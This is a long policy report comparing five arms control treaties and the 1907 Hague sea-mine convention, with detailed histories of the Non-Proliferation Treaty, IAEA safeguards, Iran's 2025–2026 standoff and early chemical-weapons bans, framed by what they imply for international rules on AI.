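# Treaties that restricted controllable technologies, and what they imply for international AI rules

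## Which treaties are these, and what does "under human control" mean?

In an arms control treaty, states accept legal limits on who may own a weapon, how many they may build, where they may put it, or whether they may use it. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, or SIPRI (2026), lists about three dozen arms control and disarmament agreements in force at the start of 2026. This report covers five of them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) limits which states may have nuclear weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) bans poison gas and similar weapons. The Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit, and the Seabed Treaty bans them on the ocean floor. Finally, a protocol (an add-on treaty) to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) bans lasers built to blind people.

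None of these weapons does anything until somebody decides to launch, release or fire it, and the danger lies mostly in what that person might decide.

That makes them an odd precedent for artificial intelligence, at first sight. Many who want binding international rules on AI argue from the fear that humans will lose control of the systems they build. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably. If that fear is mistaken, or engineers solve the problem behind it, the case for binding rules might fail, or it might only lose one of several arguments. The older treaties are relevant to this question because the fear of runaway machines played so little part in the argument for them.

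### Control, alignment and loss of control

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it, and that they cannot stop or correct it. A badly aligned system is therefore still under control if its operators can switch it off when it misbehaves. A well-aligned system can still do terrible harm if its user wants it to, for example by helping a poisoner. Better alignment does not prevent this kind of deliberate misuse, and the arms treaties dealt with a similar problem.

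From here on, a technology counts as under human control if it does harm only when its operators decide, and roughly in the way they decide. The definition allows for some error because no weapon in history would qualify otherwise. Gas drifts with the wind, warheads miss, and a laser aimed at a gunsight can injure the eye behind it. The condition on timing is stricter, and it excludes devices that go off without an operator choosing the moment.

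Under this definition, a technology can be under human control even if the people in charge are not sensible or are the wrong people. A stolen warhead in the hands of terrorists still qualifies. The standard is also fairly low, and it is arguable whether even nuclear weapons, with their history of accidents and false alarms, have always met it. The definition is adequate as a first description of the five treaties' subject matter.

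Autonomous weapons are a borderline case of human control. According to SIPRI, they are commonly described as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without human intervention. A person still decides to activate the weapon, but a sensor reading that no one saw may determine whom it hits and when. None of the five treaties restricts a weapon because it can operate this way.

### Three reasons for restricting a controllable technology

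If states were not worried about the weapon acting by itself, they needed another reason to give it up. The recurring reasons are concerns about misuse, stability and sovereignty.

Under the misuse rationale, states restrict a technology because people may use it to do grave harm. That harm includes cruelty in war as well as mass killing, so this report counts humanitarian bans on weapons that wound in especially cruel ways under misuse, though lawyers usually put them in a category of their own. Blinding lasers are the clearest example. A laser that destroys a soldier's eyesight is working as intended, and the objection is to that intention. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth concede that it is hard to say why being blinded by a laser is worse than death. They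 observe that the ban stands anyway, partly because armies may still use "dazzlers", lasers that blind only temporarily.

The stability rationale for restricting a weapon is that it makes an arms race or a war more likely, however humane or inhumane it is. In the 1960s, advances in ocean technology raised the prospect of nuclear installations on the sea floor. The Seabed Treaty was meant to head off an underwater arms race, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's guide *Seabed Treaty*. The concern was that if one side started building there, the other would feel obliged to follow, and this was reason enough for a treaty even if a missile on the seabed was no crueller than the same missile in a silo on land.

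Finally, under the sovereignty rationale, states may restrict a technology, or a claim to a place, so that no state gains power over the others or over areas that belong to nobody. The Outer Space Treaty rules out claims of sovereignty in space, according to a summary by the International Trade Centre, a UN-linked agency, so a government does not come to own any of the Moon by landing there. The treaty also bans weapons of mass destruction in orbit, a rule that looks more like a stability measure. It still lets states send weapons through space, so a long-range missile that leaves the atmosphere on its way to a target does not violate the treaty.

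A treaty can have more than one rationale. The NPT, for example, aims to limit the number of nuclear-armed states, both because fewer actors might then misuse the bomb and because fewer rivalries might turn nuclear.

These three can be compared with a list that Scharre and Lamberth (2022) drew up for a different purpose. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, they weigh a weapon's military value against its perceived "horribleness", which can come from the injuries it causes, its risks to stability, its effect on the social or political order, or the difficulty of sparing civilians. The first two correspond closely to misuse and stability. The third is related to sovereignty, but it includes fears within a society as well as between states. Their examples are the crossbow and early firearms, which people with political power tried to suppress because these weapons threatened the existing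 order. Escape from human control is not on the list. The closest item is the difficulty of sparing civilians, since a weapon can be indiscriminate because nobody is steering it any more.

### The five treaties side by side

A state that signs a treaty declares that it intends to join, but the treaty's rules usually do not bind it yet. When it ratifies the treaty, it completes its approval at home and formally accepts the treaty as law. A state that joins late can accept the treaty in a single step, called accession. A state that withdraws ends its obligations, normally after a notice period. Verification is how parties check whether the others are complying, for example through declarations, inspections and satellites.

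A state can sign a treaty and never ratify it. Bolivia signed the Seabed Treaty on 11 February 1971, the day it opened for signature, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on the Prohibition of the Emplacement of Nuclear Weapons* still shows no ratification. Withdrawal from humanitarian arms treaties was mostly theoretical until March 2025, when Lithuania left the convention on cluster munitions. SIPRI records this as the first withdrawal of its kind, and five European states followed by leaving the ban on anti-personnel mines. The Outer Space Treaty requires one year's notice of withdrawal, according to SIPRI's *Arms control and disarmament agreements* (2023).

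| Treaty | Signed | In force | Parties | What it bans | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty | 1967 | 1967 | At least 117 | Placement of nuclear and other mass-destruction weapons in orbit, on celestial bodies or elsewhere in space; military bases and weapons tests on celestial bodies | No standing body; parties may visit one another's installations on the Moon and other celestial bodies |
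| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1968 | 1970 | About 190 | Possession, for all parties except five nuclear-armed states; transfer of weapons by those five | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
| Seabed Treaty | 1971 | 1972 | 90 to 94, depending on the list | Placement of nuclear and other mass-destruction weapons, and of facilities for them, on the seabed beyond a 12-mile coastal zone | The parties themselves, by observation; they can take doubts to the UN Security Council |
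| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1993 | 1997 | 193 | Possession, transfer and use, as well as development and production | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) |
| Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons (CCW Protocol IV) | 1995 (adopted) | 1998 | 111 | Use and transfer; possession stays legal | Nobody |

The party counts have different dates and depend on which states are included. SIPRI lists 193 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention as of December 2025. UNOOSA, the UN's space office, lists 116 parties to the Outer Space Treaty at the start of 2025 in its *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on principles governing the activities of States* shows that Malaysia ratified the treaty that October. The laser figure comes from *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, published by UNODA,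 the UN's disarmament office, and dates from March 2025. The NPT total depends partly on whether one still counts North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. Lists can also differ over who qualifies as a state. SIPRI, for instance, counts Taiwan as a party to the agreements Taiwan has ratified, although many countries do not recognise it.

Even an exact count would be weak evidence of how much a treaty restrains anybody. States tend to join treaties that require only what they would have done anyway, which political scientists call a selection effect. Most parties to the Seabed Treaty never had nuclear weapons to put on the seabed, and several are landlocked.

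The treaties differ most in the "what it bans" column. Scharre and Lamberth sort arms control by the stage at which it applies, from access to the technology, through development and production, to use in war. The NPT applies at the first stage. It aims at non-proliferation, which means preventing more states or groups from getting a weapon that some already have, and it leaves the five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) with their arsenals. The CWC covers nearly every stage, for all its members. The two placement treaties forbid putting weapons in particular places, so a state can build any number of warheads without violating them.

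The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Oxford University Press, 1995) is the narrowest of these treaties. Its parties promise not to use lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, and not to transfer them to anyone. The protocol doesn't prohibit building or storing them, and its four articles don't create an inspectorate or a procedure for handling suspected violations.

Only two of the five treaties have permanent inspectors. The IAEA applies safeguards, which are accounting and inspections to check that nobody diverts civilian nuclear material to weapons, and the OPCW does comparable work for chemicals. Both deal with dual-use goods, which have civilian and military uses. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and the chemical industry handles ingredients that a weapons programme would want. Scharre and Lamberth argue that chemical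 and nuclear weapons can be developed in secret, so transparency may require a formal regime, whereas for other weapons a country's own intelligence services may be enough. In this respect, AI looks much more like nuclear and chemical technology than like missiles on the sea floor.

### A treaty that did address loss of control: the sea mines of 1907

A treaty about a weapon that escapes its user's control reads quite differently, and there is a good example from before the First World War. An automatic contact mine explodes when any hull touches it, whether the ship is a battleship or a fishing boat. If it is unanchored, it also drifts, and within a day the crew that laid it may not know where it is. Mines from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 kept sinking merchant ships after the fighting ended, and governments took up the problem at the Hague peace conference of 1907.

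The preamble to the resulting Hague Convention VIII, which the U.S. State Department reproduces in its diplomatic records, concedes that banning these mines was impossible at the time, and aims to make war less severe and peaceful shipping safer. The first article sets a design rule that allows states to lay unanchored contact mines only if they become harmless within an hour after "the person who laid them ceases to control them". Similarly, an anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose from its mooring, and a torpedo must become harmless once it has missed.

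These clauses apply once human control has ended, and they specify the state the device must then be in. The laser protocol instead depends on what the designers meant the weapon to do, and it expressly exempts blinding that is a side effect of legitimate laser use. The minelayer's intentions do not matter under the one-hour rule. A mine that is still live after two hours breaks the rule even if the crew meant no harm to neutral ships.

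The parallel with AI is limited because a drifting mine has no goals, so it cannot pursue the wrong ones, and it does not get better at avoiding minesweepers. It meets only the part of the above definition of loss of control that concerns people being unable to stop or correct what they released. None of the five treaties in the table deals with even that part. Safety engineers would recognise the 1907 remedy, a device that becomes harmless by default once nobody is controlling it.

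The convention came into force on 26 January 1910, according to the National Security Archive's *Convention Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907), but it had gaps from the start. It applied only if every state fighting in a war had joined, and governments whose mines did not yet meet the standard only had to convert them "as soon as possible", with no deadline. *1907 Hague Convention VIII Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines*, a legal study of the convention and its later history, finds that it has never strictly applied in any war since 1907 and does not cover modern influence mines, which explode without contact. The study concludes that the convention nevertheless influenced customary law on sea mines, the unwritten rules that bind states through their own practice.

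## Why did states accept the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and has it held?

Nuclear diplomacy in the 1960s began from the worry that too many governments would soon have a bomb they could decide to use, whereas the governments that met at The Hague in 1907 had worried about mines that drifted out of anyone's control. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain already had nuclear weapons, and France tested its first in February 1960. Ireland, which had no prospect of building any, had been arguing at the United Nations since 1958 that no more countries should acquire them.

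In December 1961 the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution calling for a treaty under which states with nuclear weapons would not hand over control of them or share the information needed to make them, and states without nuclear weapons would not make or acquire any. The National Security Archive describes the Irish initiative as a forerunner of the NPT, whose first two articles follow it closely.

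### Why Washington and Moscow wanted the same treaty

At a press conference in March 1963, President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have a military nuclear capability by the 1970s. Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear security, writes in the magazine Asterisk that Kennedy was relying on a secret study by the defence secretary, Robert McNamara. McNamara thought eight more states might get the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. He thought many others could follow, because the cost might fall by a factor of two to five. China and Israel had the bomb by 1973, India and South Africa got it later, and the other four never built one.

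Germany was the country on that list that alarmed Moscow. Cameron's history of Cold War arms control, *What History Can Teach* (2020), follows the historian Marc Trachtenberg in tracing the Berlin crises of 1958 and 1961 partly to Soviet fear of a West German bomb. American officials understood this fear, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk thought the Soviets might treat an independent West German nuclear force as grounds for war. Historians still dispute whether the government in Bonn wanted the bomb, but it refused to give up the option unilaterally. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer feared that giving it up would be the first step towards neutrality imposed by the superpowers.

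The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 eased the problem by prohibiting its parties from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, which made it much harder for signatories without nuclear weapons to develop them. The United States also promised to keep a large force in West Germany more or less permanently, and West Germany would have risked losing that protection if it had started a nuclear weapons programme.

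China tested a bomb in October 1964. The CIA had considered China close to bare subsistence, so poverty evidently did not stop a country from building one. A committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defence secretary, warned that if India and Egypt went nuclear, it would be unrealistic to expect Germany and other European countries to abstain. American officials also saw that a small state with a bomb would be harder to coerce. If two such states fought, Washington would have to choose between intervening, at the risk of war with the Soviet Union, and abandoning its commitments. The Soviet Union stood to lose influence in much the same way, and Cameron concludes that both powers were protecting a distribution of power that suited them.

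The United States and the Soviet Union still disagreed about NATO. The United States had proposed a "multilateral force", a fleet of missile ships with crews from several allied countries. This would have given West Germany a role in nuclear planning while Washington kept a veto over use. In the second half of 1966, as evidence grew that India was moving towards a weapon, both sides compromised. Washington quietly let the fleet project lapse, and Moscow accepted West Germany's permanent membership of NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, a consultative body. Moscow also stopped pressing for an explicit ban on NATO's existing practice of training allied personnel to deliver American nuclear weapons in wartime. The first two articles of the NPT are vague on this point because the United States wanted them to be, and the Soviet Union accepted that.

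### What the non-nuclear states got in return

In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts at the disarmament talks in Geneva. In exchange for forgoing nuclear weapons, other governments wanted civilian nuclear technology, disarmament by the nuclear powers and some protection against nuclear attack. For protection, they got only a Security Council resolution in June 1968, outside the treaty, that welcomed offers of help to any treaty member threatened with nuclear weapons.

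Mexico proposed amendments that wrote the first two demands into the treaty. According to declassified American records collected in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* (Burr, 2018), the disarmament article arose from non-nuclear states' fear "of being frozen indefinitely into second class status". Washington and Moscow supported the Mexican proposals because they needed those states' signatures.

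These concessions are easy to overstate. Diplomats often describe the NPT as a grand bargain in which most states gave up the bomb in exchange for technology and a promise of disarmament. Cameron cites research by the political scientist Dane Swango that weakens the claim that states joined for the technology. Countries outside the treaty could still get help with civilian projects, because members remained free to work with them and Washington was reluctant to cut off important holdouts such as Brazil.

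On disarmament, Cameron relies on Matthew Harries, who concludes that enough non-nuclear states valued the treaty's security benefits too highly to give them up for a firmer promise to disarm. A government that gave up the bomb could expect its neighbours to do the same. The disarmament article made signing less humiliating, because leaders could present their signature as a contribution to peace, and it gave them a standing forum in which to keep asking for disarmament. Harries's account also fits later events better than the grand bargain does, because states kept joining during decades when the arsenals grew.

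The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and came into force in March 1970.

### The treaty, article by article

The preamble to the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by UNODA, justifies the treaty on grounds of stability, because the spread of nuclear weapons "would seriously enhance the danger of nuclear war". The articles divide countries into nuclear-weapon states, defined as those that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and all others. Only five countries qualify as nuclear-weapon states. India, which first tested in 1974, could join only by giving up its weapons.

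Under Article I, the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever" (IAEA, *Text of the NPT*, 1985). They also promise not to help any non-nuclear state make them. The second promise does not cover help between nuclear states, such as American assistance to Britain.

Under Article II, non-nuclear states promise not to receive, manufacture or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them. The treaty does not define "manufacture", so a state can do a good deal of preparatory work before it clearly breaks this article.

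Article III obliges the non-nuclear states, but not the five nuclear-weapon states, to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. It also bars treaty members from exporting nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for processing it, to a non-nuclear state unless safeguards will apply.

Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy for states that comply with the treaty's first two articles. This is probably the treaty's largest practical weakness. Enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope uranium-235, and reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from spent reactor fuel, both have civilian and military uses, and the treaty bans neither. As Robichaud explains in Asterisk, a patient state can therefore get very close to having a weapon while meeting all its obligations.

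Article VI commits every party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race at an early date and on nuclear disarmament. The article contains no timetable, numerical targets or procedure for judging compliance.

Article X lets a state withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must explain those events to the other parties and to the Security Council, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. The same article set an initial term of 25 years, after which the parties would choose how long to extend the treaty. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

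### How safeguards work

A non-nuclear state first concludes a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. It then declares all its nuclear material, with quantities, forms and locations, and hands over design information for the plants that hold it. From then on, the operators keep accounts much as a bank does. They record what comes in and what goes out, and at intervals they measure what is there. The inspectors' basic sum is:

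material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − measured closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg and ships 120 kg. It should hold 280 kg. If the measured amount is 279 kg, 1 kg is unaccounted for. Somebody may have stolen it, but it may also be residue in the pipes or a weighing error.

The IAEA compares such gaps with a "significant quantity", roughly enough material to make one bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kg of uranium-235. The method works well at a small site. But at a plant that processed eight tonnes of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1 per cent would come to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so the IAEA could not rule out a diversion through bookkeeping alone.

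Inspectors therefore visit to compare the records with the material, count fuel assemblies, take samples and check that the plant matches its declared design. Between visits, they rely on seals and cameras to show whether anyone has moved or opened anything. The agency calls the result continuity of knowledge. If that continuity is lost, inspectors may have to verify the whole inventory again, because they can no longer assume that the material they last counted is still there.

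If the inspectors find a breach, they report it to the Director General, who takes it to the IAEA's 35-state Board of Governors. The Board can demand a remedy. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, explains that once the Board finds a state in non-compliance, the agency's statute requires the Board to report this to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The Security Council may then impose sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them, and these are the same five countries that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states. Inspectors cannot stop a diversion themselves and can only make it likely that others will hear of it in time to act.

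Iraq's case showed that this system's weak point was its dependence on honest declarations. Iraq was a member in good standing, and inspectors regularly visited its declared facilities at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad. After the Gulf War of 1991, other inspectors discovered a large secret weapons programme, part of it in other buildings at Tuwaitha. The IAEA could request special inspections elsewhere, but in practice it had mostly checked what states declared.

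In 1997 the IAEA's Board approved the Additional Protocol, a model for a further agreement that each state can sign. A state that accepts it declares much more, including uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material, and workshops that make parts for enrichment machines. Inspectors can visit such places at short notice, often 24 hours, and wipe surfaces to check for microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium. They can use this information to assess whether a country's account of its nuclear industry is consistent and complete.

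The protocol is voluntary, however. According to Asterisk, 140 states have it in force, but the exceptions matter more than the total. Iran, for example, applied it provisionally for some years and stopped in February 2021.

### The record since 1970

Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared. After India's test in 1974, the CIA listed ten countries with the potential and the incentive to follow. Since then, only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have built a bomb, and South Africa later gave up its weapons. Political scientists disagree about how much of this restraint the treaty caused. Robichaud attributes much of it to American and Soviet protection of allies, export controls, and the threat of sanctions or attack.

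India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, so they did not violate it by building nuclear weapons. The treaty also gave nobody a legal right to inspect their weapons programmes. France and China stayed out until 1992, although they could have joined earlier and kept their arsenals. West Germany, which the treaty was partly designed to restrain, signed in 1969 but did not ratify until 1975.

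South Africa is the only country that built nuclear weapons of its own and then dismantled them. It had six by 1989, when the government decided to scrap them. It joined the NPT in 1991 and disclosed the programme in 1993. IAEA inspectors then had to use old production records to check that South Africa had declared all its bomb-grade uranium. They could do so because the government cooperated, so South Africa is a poor guide to cases where a government resists. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also joined as non-nuclear states, after agreeing to give up the Soviet weapons left on their soil.

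Libya had belonged to the treaty for almost three decades when it admitted in December 2003 that it had tried to build a nuclear bomb. It had bought enrichment equipment and a weapon design from the network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who sold nuclear technology abroad. Western intelligence agencies had intercepted a shipment of parts two months earlier, and the Libyan government wanted to end its isolation. It let American, British and IAEA teams remove or supervise what was left of the programme. As in Iraq, safeguards played little part in the discovery.

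The accounting did work in North Korea's case. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but delayed its safeguards agreement until 1992, when it declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. Laboratory analysis of the inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times. The IAEA asked for a special inspection of two suspected waste sites, and North Korea responded in March 1993 by announcing its withdrawal from the treaty. It suspended that decision one day before the three-month notice period ended. A deal with the United States then froze its plutonium production for about eight years.

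When the deal collapsed, North Korea announced in January 2003 that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice period. Some governments never accepted this argument. The Security Council imposed no sanctions over the withdrawal itself. North Korea tested its first bomb in October 2006, and sanctions since then have not made it disarm. Inspectors had detected the violation more than a decade before the test, while there was still time to prevent a bomb, but the states with the power to respond could not agree on anything that worked.

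### Iran, the current test

Iran joined the treaty when it came into force, and it maintains that its nuclear programme is peaceful. According to NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group, the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and asked for the case to be reported to the Security Council in February 2006, and the Council adopted Resolution 1696, its first on the programme, that July, about ten months after the finding. Sanctions followed, and a 2015 agreement limited the programme in exchange for relief from them. The United States left the agreement in 2018. Iran then dropped the limits step by step and from 2021 enriched uranium to 60 per cent, well above what power stations use.

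The present dispute began with traces of uranium at sites that Iran had never declared. Western officials suspect that the traces are remnants of a secret weapons programme that ended in 2003. In June 2025 the IAEA's Board found that Iran had failed to cooperate with the investigation and was in non-compliance. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, starting a twelve-day war that the United States joined. A second war began on 28 February 2026 and brought more attacks on nuclear facilities.

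Iran has not let inspectors into its bombed nuclear sites since June 2025. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to have been operating, and that Iran has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium. The IAEA puts that stock at about 441 kg (972 pounds), enriched up to 60 per cent. If all of it were enriched to 60 per cent, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, slightly more than ten of the IAEA's significant quantities. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, has said there is enough material for as many as ten bombs, if Iran chose to enrich it further and build them.

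Inspectors may not have found everything in Iran. In November 2026, The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reported that the agency had admitted it did not know the exact location of an underground enrichment site at Isfahan, or whether the site held any nuclear material. The only inspections that autumn took place at Bushehr, an undamaged power station that runs on Russian fuel.

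The Board delayed reporting Iran to the UN Security Council for more than a year. The UK government and its co-sponsors listed the postponements, from June 2025 through several later meetings, and argued that the delays had led Iran to cooperate less. On 9 September 2026 the Board voted to report Iran, by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions. China, Russia and Niger voted against, diplomats told the Associated Press in *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). New sanctions are unlikely, according to the same article, because China and Russia can veto them. When the Security Council met on 27 October, Grossi again asked for immediate access but did not get it.

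Iran's case for refusing is partly an excuse, but it also has some merit. Its ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, argued before the vote that continuing military operations made inspections "materially impossible". The deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, complained that Iran's enemies had attacked safeguarded plants and then used the resulting disruption as a pretext. The NPT does not prohibit its members from bombing facilities under inspection. Iran also has reason to think that detailed information about its surviving uranium could help someone target it.

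The four Western governments counter by citing Grossi's statements that no technical obstacle prevents a visit and that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards obligations on its own. If a war suspended them, any government expecting an attack could legally hide its nuclear material just when others most needed to know where it was. The inspectors have the stronger legal argument, but it has not gained them access to the uranium.

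In late November the two sides still disagreed about what should happen first. The New Indian Express' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) describes a confidential IAEA report in which Iran reaffirmed its commitment to safeguards but ruled out talks on monitoring while the American president was threatening further attacks. According to Rahman's *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* (2026), Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, added on 29 November that the IAEA could not demand inspections of the attacked sites while it was unwilling to condemn the attacks. Eslami also said Iran had no objection in principle to readmitting inspectors everywhere.

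Iranian politicians are debating whether to leave the treaty. Members of parliament sent a withdrawal bill to the chamber's presiding board in September, according to the state broadcaster Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal* (2026). On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, called for a review of membership, as Diao and Shadati (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. On 23 November Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs the parliament's national security committee, said parliament could pass an exit law quickly once the leadership decided, according to the Russian parliamentary newspaper Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026).

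At that point the leadership had not decided. Iranian politicians have threatened to leave the treaty before, so a bill in parliament is weak evidence that Iran will leave. If Iran gave notice, its membership and its safeguards agreement would both end after three months, and inspectors would lose their legal right to inspect the missing uranium. Other governments may notice that two nuclear-armed states bombed Iran while it was still in the treaty, whereas North Korea left, built the bomb and has not suffered such an attack. Iran's breaches partly explain the difference, but the comparison gives a nervous government little encouragement to stay.

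### The failed review conference of 2026

The treaty's members meet about every five years to review it, and by custom they try to adopt a final document by consensus. In New York in May 2026, they failed for the third time in a row. In 2015, the United States blocked the document because of a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022, Russia objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine.

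This time the main dispute was about Iran. According to Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, the last draft included a sentence declaring that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The American delegation insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it, and objected that the drafters had removed an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw that the delegations could not agree and never submitted the text for adoption.

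Viet had already cut the draft from 13 pages to eight in search of a compromise. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists the passages removed, including those on North Korea, a successor to the expired US–Russian arms treaty and a commitment not to use nuclear weapons first. The drafters also dropped a reference to maintaining human control over nuclear weapons before the final draft failed for other reasons. That reference was one of the few places in the treaty's recent diplomacy where control of the weapon itself came up.

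The practical damage is hard to measure. A final document would not have changed anyone's legal obligations, and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, pointed out that those obligations all remain in force. The members have scheduled the next conference for 2031. They lost one useful reform, a session at that conference in which the nuclear states would have had to discuss their national reports in front of the other members. Viet called a third failure "disastrous" for the regime, though the treaty had survived the first two without losing a member.

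### The charge of inequality, and the nuclear states' reply

One complaint about the treaty's fairness is that it lets five countries keep weapons that everyone else must give up, only because those five got them first. The nuclear states cannot really deny this. Their best defence is that none of the five would have disarmed first in 1968, so the alternative to the treaty was more states with nuclear weapons.

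The other complaint is that the five have not kept their side of the deal even as the treaty defines it. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026), by the director of the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, argues that none of them can credibly claim to comply with Article VI. Kimball notes that Russia and the United States have no agreed limits on their arsenals for the first time since 1972, and that no nuclear-armed states are negotiating any. At the 2026 conference, the five worked together to remove any commitment to begin disarmament negotiations from the draft, leaving only a call for "constructive dialogue".

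In public, the nuclear powers tend to answer by blaming one another. The American delegation accused China of expanding its arsenal, said all five powers share the duty under Article VI, and noted that it had offered talks among them. China's representative, Sun Xiaobo, dismissed the offer as an attempt by the country with the largest arsenal to shift its responsibility onto others. Russia and China expressed regret that Washington had not taken up chances to negotiate a successor to the expired treaty. Britain and France joined the United States in calling for talks among all five. A country that wants disarmament could hold any of these positions, but each also gives it an excuse not to disarm first.

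The nuclear states could make better arguments. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, mostly through American and Russian cuts. Cameron also points out that Article VI commits states to pursue negotiations rather than to conclude them.

In 1996, the International Court of Justice took a stricter view of the treaty's disarmament duty. In a non-binding advisory opinion, the judges unanimously found that states must bring disarmament negotiations to a conclusion as well as pursue them. Even the looser reading requires states to pursue negotiations. The claim that nuclear-armed states were doing so was reasonable while Washington and Moscow were bargaining over numbers of weapons, but it is much weaker in a year when no such negotiations are taking place.

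Many non-nuclear states have stopped waiting for the NPT's five nuclear-armed members to disarm. In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. None of those 122 countries has left the NPT in protest over Article VI, the treaty's disarmament clause. They would gain little by leaving, since their neighbours would be free to start building nuclear weapons and the five would keep their arsenals.

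## How did chemical weapons come to be banned, and who has broken the ban?

The Chemical Weapons Convention applies the same rules to every member, unlike the NPT, whose unequal rules are what non-nuclear states resent most about it. The two countries with by far the largest chemical stockpiles had to destroy them. Governments took most of a century to reach this agreement, and they started from a much weaker promise.

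### From Ypres to the Geneva Protocol

In 1899, at the first Hague peace conference, a group of mostly European governments agreed not to fire projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. Armies had almost no such shells yet, so they gave up little by agreeing. On 22 April 1915, German troops near the Belgian town of Ypres opened several thousand cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas into the Allied trenches. Germany's defenders could argue that this did not break the agreement, because the gas came from cylinders rather than projectiles. Britain released chlorine at Loos that September, and some of it drifted back over British soldiers. Both sides later moved on to phosgene, which damages the lungs, and mustard gas, which burns the skin, eyes and airways.

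Gas killed about 90,000 soldiers in the First World War and injured roughly a million, by the usual estimates. The deaths were around 1% of the war's military deaths, and gas did not decide any major campaign.

The Geneva Protocol came out of a 1925 conference on the arms trade. The United States proposed a ban on exporting poison gas. Countries without a chemical industry objected that this would leave them vulnerable to countries with one, and the delegates agreed to ban the use of gas in war instead. At Poland's suggestion, they added bacteriological weapons.

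The Protocol is about a page long. It allows states to make and store gas, and it has no inspectors. Many of the states that joined, including France, Britain and the Soviet Union, attached reservations under which they were bound only towards other parties, and only until an enemy used gas first. For these states the ban was a promise not to use gas first, and it gave every large army a legal reason to hold a stockpile for retaliation. In 1926 the US army's Chemical Warfare Service, veterans' groups and the chemical industry lobbied successfully against the Protocol, and the US Senate did not approve it until the 1970s.

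Italy, a party to the Protocol, sprayed mustard gas on Ethiopian soldiers and civilians in 1935 and 1936. Japan, which had signed the Protocol but not ratified it, used gas in China from 1937. Neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate with gas. In the Second World War, the main powers largely refrained from using gas on the battlefields of Europe, although they held huge stocks and Germany had discovered nerve agents, which kill by disrupting the signals between nerves and muscles. But the Nazi government used gas to murder millions of people in extermination camps.

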